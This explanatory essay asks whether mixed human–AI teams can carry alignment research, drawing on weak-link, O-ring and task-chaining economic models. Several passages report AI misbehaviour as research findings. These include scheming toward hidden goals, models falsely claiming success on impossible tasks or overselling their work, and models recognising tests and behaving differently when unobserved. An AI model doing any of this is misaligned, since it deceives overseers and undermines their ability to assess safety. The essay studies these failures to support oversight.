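# Human–AI research teams and the uneven abilities of AI: can they carry alignment research?

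## What is the plan to align AI with mixed human–AI research teams?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This gets harder as systems grow more capable, because people have more trouble telling whether a system is doing what they intended.

The long-term worry is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Present alignment methods rely on human supervision. For example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, argues that these methods will not scale because people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It adds that nobody yet has a method that will scale.

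Under one strategy, called alignment bootstrapping, researchers would work with each generation of AI on the research that makes the next generation safe, rather than try to solve the whole problem by human effort alone. A mixed team is a group of people and AI systems that share the tasks in one piece of research.

### One turn of the cycle

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in some detail in order to criticise it. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They picture AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Suppose a developer already uses Agent N and wants to release Agent N+1.

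1. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1, and test them.
2. The team combines the results into an "overall safety assessment". This is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1.
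4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2, and the cycle starts again.

The plan resembles a proof by induction. It needs a starting point, an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and steps small enough that each agent and its human colleagues can align the next agent.

Unlike a step in a proof, though, each step here gives only a probability. If every assessment had a 98% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, ten in a row would all be right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). So the assessments have to be very good, and they also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the agents to which a team gives a 95% chance of being safe should turn out to be safe. Agent N+1 will also do research itself, so the team must estimate whether anyone will be able to assess that research properly, because an agent with no hidden objective can still do bad science.

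In the sketch by Bowkis and colleagues, the division of labour shifts as the cycle repeats. Early on, agents optimise against measures that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while people set the direction and put together the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures, and increasingly write the assessments too. People then act roughly like a funding body, evaluating the results, steering at a high level and deciding who gets resources.

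### Why the team has to be mixed

AI systems have a jagged capability profile, meaning they are well above human level at some tasks and well below it at others that look equally hard. If AI ability rose evenly across tasks, there would be little to say about mixed teams, because AI would be worse than people at research, then about as good, then better.

MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes an early study of how AI's uneven abilities affect highly skilled workers. Workers who used AI performed up to 40% better than those who did not on tasks within its abilities, but performance dropped by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside them. The models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the mechanism is still worth knowing. Some of the wrong answers looked credible, so workers had little warning that the task was beyond the AI's abilities.

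Much of the jaggedness in AI's research abilities follows a distinction that Jan Leike drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Leike led alignment work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

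Developers can train a model on crisp tasks by letting it try many times and scoring each attempt automatically. Fuzzy tasks give a much poorer training signal. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. Similarly, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt finds that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. They do this mostly on tasks that are larger and harder, that fall outside straightforward software engineering, or that a program cannot easily check.

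This is awkward for alignment, which involves more fuzzy work than ordinary AI development. A team can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting and repeating. Safety is harder to test because it depends on what the model would do in a situation where it could cause serious harm, and nobody can responsibly put it there to find out. Researchers instead study stand-ins (honesty tests, weaker models, signals inside the network) and then have to argue that their findings apply to the real situation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgments of the answers to some of these questions are systematically wrong.

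Some fuzzy tasks can be made crisper, however. Anthropic now measures alignment partly by automated auditing. One AI agent places the model under study in a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the transcript, which gives researchers a number they can try to improve. Leike thinks similar measures are possible in many areas of alignment research, and he is probably right that they increase the share of the work AI can do. He also calls the auditing measure very imperfect. Someone still has to judge whether the score reflects what people care about, and that judgement is as fuzzy as before.

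### How the idea developed

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. The product would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts.

Leike argued partly that evaluating an idea is often easier than having it. A model could generate a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best. He also thought that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let a laboratory turn computing power into progress. He thought the main drawback was that such a system might accelerate AI in general more than alignment, because the daily work of the two is so similar.

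Early in 2023 a different proposal, cyborgism, appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its proponents wanted people to direct language models, rather than to build autonomous researchers. They started from base models, which are trained only to predict text. These models were very fast and had enormous breadth, but they drifted off topic and lost track of long documents. Most developers saw this as a defect to fix. The cyborgists thought fixing it was dangerous, because a model that pursues goals over long periods is the kind of system that might escape human control. With a tool called Loom, a researcher could have the model write many continuations of a text as a branching tree, prune the useless branches and continue from the promising ones.

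Some readers doubted that the person would be the only one steering, because the model's text influences what the person thinks next. Others expected autonomous agents to outcompete this approach because the human in the loop would slow it down. Developers have since built such agents, and models can now keep to a goal for hours, so cyborgism's technical premise is outdated. Its division of labour, in which humans provide direction and models produce output, remains and is shared by mixed teams.

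In July 2023, OpenAI instead set the goal of building a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments on its own. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, describes a two-stage plan to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then have it solve the rest of the alignment problem.

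Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave the most careful defence of the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sets a higher standard for Leike's minimal product, defining it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, using only human labour or building this product first. Building the product is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the product and then continue with far more help. And they might be able to build the product even if they could not build an aligned superintelligence alone.

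Carlsmith also proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using the extra labour to improve the methods for checking conceptual alignment research. He thinks empirical research resembles normal science, in which researchers run experiments, form hypotheses and test new predictions, and people have a decent record of evaluating such work. No experiment or proof can settle conceptual questions, such as whether an entire safety strategy is sound, so people mostly have to think and argue about them. He distinguishes his milestone from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Human supervision might still matter even when the automated researchers are well above human level.

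Both OpenAI's goal and Carlsmith's milestone describe a system that matches people in every respect. The case for mixed teams is that a system with uneven abilities can still be useful. Carlsmith allows for this, since he expects people to build the minimal product with help from AI systems that fall short of it. Leike goes further in *Alignment is not solved*, arguing that researchers will get far more done once AI handles all the engineering, even if the parts of research that depend on taste prove hard to automate.

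### An example: the honesty project

A hypothetical project based on a real problem helps show how much of the work AI could take on now. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 coding tasks that were impossible to complete, the model falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI documentation cited by Bowkis and colleagues. In the hypothetical project, a mixed team wants to know whether a new training method fixes this fault in Agent N+1.

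| Task | What it involves here | Kind of task | Who could do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Decide that false reports of success deserve the effort | Fuzzy | People, with suggestions from AI |
| Design the experiment | Devise impossible tasks, a fair comparison and a disguise for the test | Mostly fuzzy | People and AI together |
| Write the code | Build the test environment and the scoring program | Mostly crisp | AI |
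| Run the experiment | Train two versions of the model and collect their transcripts | Mostly crisp | AI, with people on call |
| Interpret the results | Read the transcripts and explain any difference | Partly fuzzy | AI for the reading, people for the explanation |
| Judge what it shows about safety | Decide how far the result supports releasing Agent N+1 | Fuzzy | People |

The entries for AI rest largely on Leike's account of work at Anthropic. By January 2026, Claude wrote almost all the research code there, did most of the transcript reading and could carry out standard procedures, such as fine-tuning a model and running evaluations, mostly by itself. It had also passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview, which is why AI gets a part in choosing the question. Leike is well placed to know, but he is describing his own company's product. Models have improved since, so AI's share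 may be larger by now. Leike also reports that in an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools, which is a lot but less than one might guess if Claude writes almost all the code.

The rows also affect one another. An agent that writes the code for the honesty project makes dozens of small choices about what to log, which transcripts to flag and how to present the outcome, and several of these are fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A mistake like this in a crisp row would undermine the conclusion in the last row.

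Suppose false reports fall from 29% to 3% in the experiment. The new method may have made the model more honest. Or the model may have learned to recognise impossible tasks as tests, in which case it will still make false claims when it doesn't think it is being tested. Telling these apart takes research judgment, the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust and see when an approach won't work. Leike says decisions of taste take up only a very small part of his researchers' time. That is somewhat reassuring about the workload, but the time these decisions take is little indication of how much depends on them.

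The plan therefore works only if people and AI can between them do every necessary task. Even if AI does the tasks in four of the six rows superbly, the plan fails if neither partner can do the one in the last row, or if the team misjudges which partner to trust with it.

The humans must also keep up with their AI partners' output and with the arrival of the next generation. Carlsmith regards it as a recipe for disaster if AI speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still waits on slow, scarce people, unless developers hold back or little safety work turns out to be needed. He thinks this constraint could be loosened by letting the automated research run while people evaluate it as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. In the honesty project, that could work well for the code and the runs, where a late correction sets the work back a few days, but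 not for the judgment in the last row, which the developer needs before it releases Agent N+1.

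## Does one skill that AI lacks hold back the whole of research?

People on a mixed team can supply the judgment that AI lacks, but they do so slowly, while AI gets through the rest of the work faster every year. Weakest-link models, in which the task done slowest or worst limits total output, can be used to estimate how much this holds the team back. The estimate depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured well for research. Some plausible values imply that unlimited AI work would only double a team's output, while others imply a several-hundredfold increase.

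### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and k is how many times faster that part now goes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding, running experiments and reading transcripts, and 20 on judgment. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Making that part another ten times faster only shortens the project to 20.8 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never be more than fivefold.

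The law may explain why Anthropic's alignment managers valued their AI tools only as much as 10–25% of their staff. It predicts that figure if the tools made 10–25% of the team's work almost instant and left the rest as slow as before. But the poll was informal, so the match may be a coincidence.

The limit is stricter than in Amdahl's law if research needs AI work and human judgment in fixed proportions. Amdahl's law assumes that people can spend the time they save on the judgment that the next project needs. Suppose instead that a laboratory has many engineers and one person with good research judgment, who is already fully booked. If AI made the engineering ten times faster, the laboratory would finish no more projects, because the engineers can't do her job. The number of projects it finishes is Y = min(A, H), where A is the number for which there is enough AI work and H the number for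 which there is enough human judgment.

### How easily can AI work replace human judgment?

Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, which covers both of these cases and many milder ones:

Y = (s·A^ρ + (1 − s)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is the team's research output.
- A is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human judgment, each measured as a multiple of its present amount.
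- s is the weight of the tasks AI does, and 1 − s the weight of the tasks left to people. At the starting point these are also the two groups' shares of the total cost.
- ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), through σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If human judgment becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI work, a team that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of AI work to human judgment by σ percent.

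Now hold human judgment at H = 1 and let AI work grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero and the AI term disappears. What remains is (1 − s)^(1/ρ), which is the ceiling on output. With s = 0.8, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Output with 10 times the AI work | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
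| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 625 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 39.8 | no ceiling |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law because the two formulas are the same when ρ = −1. There is also no ceiling for values above 1.

With ten times the AI work, a team at σ = 0.5 produces 3.6 times as much as before and a team at σ = 1 produces 6.3 times as much. Research output can be measured only roughly, so those gains would be hard to tell apart. With a hundred times the AI work, the gap is about eightfold. A laboratory therefore can't learn much about its ceiling from the gains it has made so far. Even a team with a high ceiling may need an enormous increase in AI work to get near it. At σ = 0.8, a team would need about 200,000 times the present amount of AI work to reach even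 half of its ceiling of 625 times its present output.

The formula also shows why the team has to be mixed. If the elasticity is 1 or below, output is zero when H, the amount of good human judgment, is zero, however much AI work there is. Near a ceiling, doubling the AI work adds almost nothing, but output still rises in proportion to H.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that matter for AI's effect on different research fields: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. These correspond roughly to s, A and σ. The formula leaves out quality, even though a mistake in one task can spoil good work in all the others. The O-ring model accounts for this.

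### What growth economists expect

The best-developed weakest-link models describe whole economies. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used one to study AI as a form of automation. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci summarise their work in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI could in principle take over producing ideas and make growth infinite, but the sectors that are hard to improve keep it bounded.

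Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford, have since put numbers on the argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which means weak links constrain output very strongly. If software accounts for 2% of the economy and AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 2%. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%.

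Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence covers American businesses from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. On this account, making machines better at their old tasks soon adds little to productivity, and most growth comes from giving them new tasks. This reading of history is plausible, but the measurements behind it are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halve the rate of automation based on ChatGPT's answers, that figure falls to 0.1.

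In their simulation of the future, automation helps produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

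These figures are sensitive to details. The March 2026 draft has the 10% figure, but Charles Jones's talk that May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), showed growth of 13% in 2040 for the same scenario. The simulations also show why the long run is hard to foresee. In the slower scenario, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which people always do 3% of tasks.

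Other people who take AI seriously think the economists are badly wrong about the speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. Economists also disagree among themselves. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and his co-authors allows growth to become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

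Very little of this tests the claim about research. Jones and Tonetti's simulation assumes that society spends a fixed share of its output on producing ideas, so automation reaches research at the same pace as everything else. The model doesn't treat research judgment separately. Charles Jones does make that distinction in a paper with the same title as his talk, where he writes that computers can invert matrices at great speed but people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise find AI strong at design, as with the protein model AlphaFold, and describe the tools for generating questions as subtler. Both papers give reason to think that AI's abilities are uneven across the stages of research, but neither gives a value for σ.

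### Has anyone measured the elasticity for research?

Economists assume different values for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy. Bazzichi and colleagues model research tasks specifically, and they multiply the tasks together in a way that implies an elasticity of exactly 1, so unlimited AI work would mean unlimited research effort in their model.

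The closest thing to a measurement is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which studies how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power at AI companies. Whether AI can replace human judgment is a different question, but the two are related because even a perfect artificial researcher has to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as the cost of one changed relative to the other.

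The result depends on how the paper defines the inputs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. That suggests that computing power and labor replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so the cost of an experiment close to the size of a leading model rose faster than wages. If the relevant input is the number of such experiments, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the paper's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions.

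So data from the same companies and years can produce an estimate near the top of the plausible range or at the very bottom. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. I put very little weight on either estimate.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

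In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI development. They ask when its acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement even with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. Better AI adds to research effort, research effort makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if one extra unit of capability leads, through this loop, to more than one further unit.

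They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more training efficiency, because both have grown about threefold a year. Judging by past models, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a one-point gain must raise research effort by about 15% to produce another one-point gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the switch made its research 15% more productive.

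The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold uplift would give only about 4%. Reaching 15% a point would have required about a ninefold uplift.

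This is decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun, but weak evidence about what comes next. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return on each point is rising. Two of them, who work at the research organisation METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In their model, a shortage of human labour weakens the loop. If AI can do only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks taste, each further gain in capability adds less to research effort. They don't estimate the size of this effect, but they work through a related case in which training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. If the algorithms use equal amounts of computing power at first, a tenfold improvement in one makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and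 no improvement can make it more than twice as efficient. Progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can work on the other algorithm too.

### Can a team get round the weak link?

The models above mostly assume a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can redesign their work. Automated auditing, for example, replaces some human reading with a score. Jones and Tonetti argue that people usually invent new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, such inventions raise productivity at the same task. They also point out that when every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output. Mixed teams have already added tasks, such as checking whether an agent found a shortcut to a good score. Redesign helps most when it lets AI take over a task completely, which automated auditing does not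 yet do.

The human share of the work can also shrink. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving it from 20% to 10% raises the ceiling from 5 to 10, and at 0.67 it raises the ceiling from 25 to 100. Weak-link theorists accept this, but claim that the large gains arrive only after AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI work on 80% of the tasks doubles output. With 95% of the tasks, output rises to 3.6 times its original level, and with 99% to about 7 times. Leike's observation that decisions of taste take up very little of his researchers' time is therefore good news only if the elasticity is not too low.

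Judgment takes a larger share of the time once AI speeds up everything else. In the 100-day project, it took 20% of the time at first and 71% after AI cut the total to 28 days. Charles Jones sees the same effect in computing. A phone holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer could in the early 1970s, yet information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of American income, because its price fell so fast.

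AI might make up for a lack of judgment with volume, as in Leike's early proposal to have a model generate many alignment ideas. Weak-link models allow for this more than one might expect. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so ten machines, each a tenth as productive as a person, can replace that person if they are cheap enough.

Making up for a missing skill with volume assumes that mediocre work adds up. It does for reading transcripts, and for any problem with a reliable test that lets a program discard the failures. I doubt that it does for deciding whether a result shows that a model is safe, since a thousand copies of an AI system with the same blind spot will tend to make the same mistake. If people have to choose instead, the bottleneck returns, because one person spending a minute on each of a million ideas would need about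 eight years of full-time work. Experiments on automated alignment research can test how much volume helps in practice.

Weak links may hold back alignment more than the rest of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and more of the work in alignment is hard to check. Suppose people still have to do 20% of alignment research but only 5% of the research that makes models more capable. At an elasticity of 0.5, alignment research could become at most 5 times faster and capabilities research at most 20 times faster, so with enough AI work alignment would fall behind by a factor of four. Output near the ceiling rises in proportion to human judgment, so a laboratory could close this gap by moving people to alignment. It would need to quadruple the number of people with good judgment in alignment relative to the number working on capabilities.

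## Do people achieve more when AI takes over the rest of their work?

A researcher who no longer writes code has more time to think about results, and may judge them better. Weakest-link models leave this out because they treat human judgment as a fixed supply that the rest of the work has to wait for. Models of complementarity include it. Two partners are complements if more or better work by one raises the value of the other's work. In one recent model, this effect is so strong that a team can gain from a machine that is worse than a person at every task it takes over. This holds only if people do better work when they have more time for it, which is doubtful for some kinds of research judgment.

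### When one bad task spoils the product

The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which is about workers and firms. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made its rubber seals, called O-rings, malfunction.

In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and each has a quality q between 0 and 1. This is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Leaving out capital and the size of the firm, the qualities multiply:

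output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a team does each of ten tasks at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps about 60% of its full value, and at 0.99 it keeps about 90%. If one task has a quality of 0.5, the team loses half of the value it would have kept from the other nine.

Good work on one task is worth more when the other tasks also go well. Raising the quality of the last task from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to output if the earlier work preserved 90% of the value, but only 0.03 if it preserved 30%. So a laboratory with excellent AI has the most to gain from people with excellent judgment. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, since two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one, so in this model a laboratory can't make up for poor judgment by producing more work.

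Kremer also considers products made in stages, where workers can spot a mistake and stop before wasting more effort. The most skilled people should work on the last stages of these products, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. In the honesty project, the last stage is judging whether the result supports releasing the new model. A mistake at that stage could be worse than in Kremer's model, where a firm can lose at most the product.

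### What the freed time is worth

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a project has five tasks, and the quality of a person's work on each equals the share of time spent on it. Output is the product of the five qualities. A person working alone spends a fifth of the time on each task, so output is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If a machine takes four tasks, the person spends all their time on the fifth and does it perfectly. Output is then θ⁴, where θ (theta) is the machine's quality on each task. This is more than the person achieved alone if θ is above about 0.13.

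The table gives output as a multiple of what the person produces alone.

| Tasks the machine takes | Person's quality on each remaining task | Machine quality needed to beat the person alone | Output if θ = 0.15 | Output if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.6 | 98 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 195 |
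| 5 | – | 0.20 | 0.2 | 98 |

At θ = 0.15, the machine is worse at every task than the person was, yet when it takes over four tasks, the team produces 1.6 times as much as the person did alone. The multiples in the last column are so large only because the person starts out doing every task at 20% quality, which is unrealistic, so their pattern matters more than their size.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that nobody can work out the value of automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes the return on automating the others. At θ = 0.5, automating the first task adds about 5 times the person's original output, and automating the fourth adds about 98 times that original output.

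They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when machines improve smoothly. Suppose the tool for each task costs 20 times the value of the person's original output. At θ = 0.5, one or two tools cost more than they bring in, but four tools cost 80 times the original output and bring in 194 times. A laboratory that gives up on AI after one tool brings little benefit may be stopping too early.

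Finally, they conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. In the example, replacing the person on the fifth task with a machine of quality 0.5 halves the output. The person's advantage on that one task is now worth far more than the whole project was before. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

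A laboratory may still keep fewer people. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's blog, explains the same model and points out that employment also depends on demand. If ten workers become ten times as productive but customers want no more of the product, nine of them lose their jobs. An AI developer could use the gain to do much more alignment research, or to do the same amount with fewer people.

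### Why the order of the tasks matters

In the O-ring model, it doesn't matter which tasks are adjacent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. AI can do several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a person checks only the output of the last one. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. When each step succeeds with probability q and a check takes time t, a chain of n steps takes t/qⁿ of human time on average.

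A step that AI can't do adds more checking time in the middle of a task than at the end. Suppose that AI can do four of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and that a check takes a day. If the human step comes last, the AI can do the other four as one chain, which takes about 1.5 days of checking on average (1/0.9⁴). If the human step comes in the middle, the AI has to do two chains of two steps, which take about 2.5 days (2/0.9²). The difference disappears when AI succeeds at fewer than about 71% of steps, because the team would then check halfway through anyway.

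The order of the steps can even determine whether a team uses AI at all. One example in the paper has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24.

If different people do the steps, they also have to hand work over to each other. The person receiving it needs to know what has been done, why, and what state the work is in. This is easier at a natural break, such as a finished design, than in the middle of a task. The honesty project seems well suited to this, because writing the code and running the experiment are consecutive steps, and people choose the question beforehand and judge the result afterwards. But if the code involves dozens of small fuzzy choices that a person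 should check, those checks interrupt the sequence and much of the benefit disappears.

Teams can avoid these interruptions by letting AI do steps that people do better. In another example from the paper, AI has only a 30% chance of success at the middle of three steps, and a person would do that step in less time. Still, having AI do all three steps takes the least time, at 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whoever does it faster.

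That advice is good only if the final check catches every failure, which is an assumption of the model. A team that followed it in the honesty project might stop checking the test environment and check only the final report. It could then miss a file name that revealed the test to the AI, because the report would look the same whether or not the name had given the test away. Alignment teams may need to keep some checkpoints that they would drop if they considered only time.

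Demirer and colleagues find some support for their theory in data on occupations and business processes. People are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighbouring steps, and they use less AI overall when the steps suited to it are scattered. These are correlations across ordinary jobs, and a language model generated the order of the tasks in one of the two datasets. The findings make the mechanism more believable but don't show how large its effect is in research.

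### Two models of scientific work

Agrawal and colleagues apply the multiplicative idea to science. In their model, scientific productivity is the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the total, but their formula doesn't cap productivity the way weakest-link models do. A tenfold improvement in design multiplies productivity by ten even if scientists get no better at choosing questions.

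They expect AI to help people search through large numbers of possible ideas and designs, while people supply the judgment, including sensitivity to context and the ability to weigh conflicting aims and guess at causes. They assume that such judgment will remain hard for AI for about ten years. The model therefore describes what people contribute while AI lacks judgment, but it isn't evidence of how long that will last. The gains in the model depend on how many scientists are experts at using AI, as well as on how good the tools are.

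Johan Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026) asks what happens to the size of a laboratory. A leader has a fixed amount of judgment, C, and a fixed amount of attention to divide among projects. Other researchers and AI do the "execution", such as coding, experiments and proofs. If X is the total amount of execution, the laboratory's output is

Y = C^(1−β) · X^β

where β (beta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution. Better AI has two opposing effects on staff numbers. It makes execution cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more work, but people do a smaller share of that work.

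In Fourie's benchmark, β = 0.6 and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. With those values, automating half of the execution makes the staff about 2.2 times as large. The staff peaks at about 6.5 times its original size when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls to 2.5 times at 99%, and at full automation only the leader remains. But if people always have to do a fifth of the execution, the staff never shrinks and ends up almost five times as large. Alignment research may be closer to this case, which would mean that good AI increases the need for alignment researchers for a long time.

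Unlike the worker in the focus model, the leader wasn't doing the execution before, so AI frees none of the leader's time and creates far more work to direct. Full automation at the benchmark values gives the laboratory about 316 times as much execution and 32 times as much output, while the leader's attention per unit of work falls by a factor of 316. The leader's judgment still becomes more valuable, because doubling it doubles output at any level of AI, and AI makes that output larger. A mixed team could be in either situation. A researcher who used to write her own code gains time, while a manager who already delegated it mainly gains more results to read.

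So far there is little evidence for or against the model. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025, and found no detectable difference in team size between those whose work was more exposed to AI and those whose work was less exposed. According to a survey he cites, researchers' use of coding agents surged in late December 2025, so any effect would have come too late for his data. He predicts a peak around 2028 for teams whose work AI can do completely, if they eventually adopt it completely. If adoption stops between 80% and 100%, he puts the chance of any peak at only about 50%.

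### Does more time lead to better judgment?

Gans states that the focus effect works only if the quality of human work depends on attention. In the five-task example, quality rises in proportion to time, so a machine that takes four tasks only has to be about 67% as good at them as the person was. If quality rose with the square root of time, the machine would have to be 82% as good. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to match the person.

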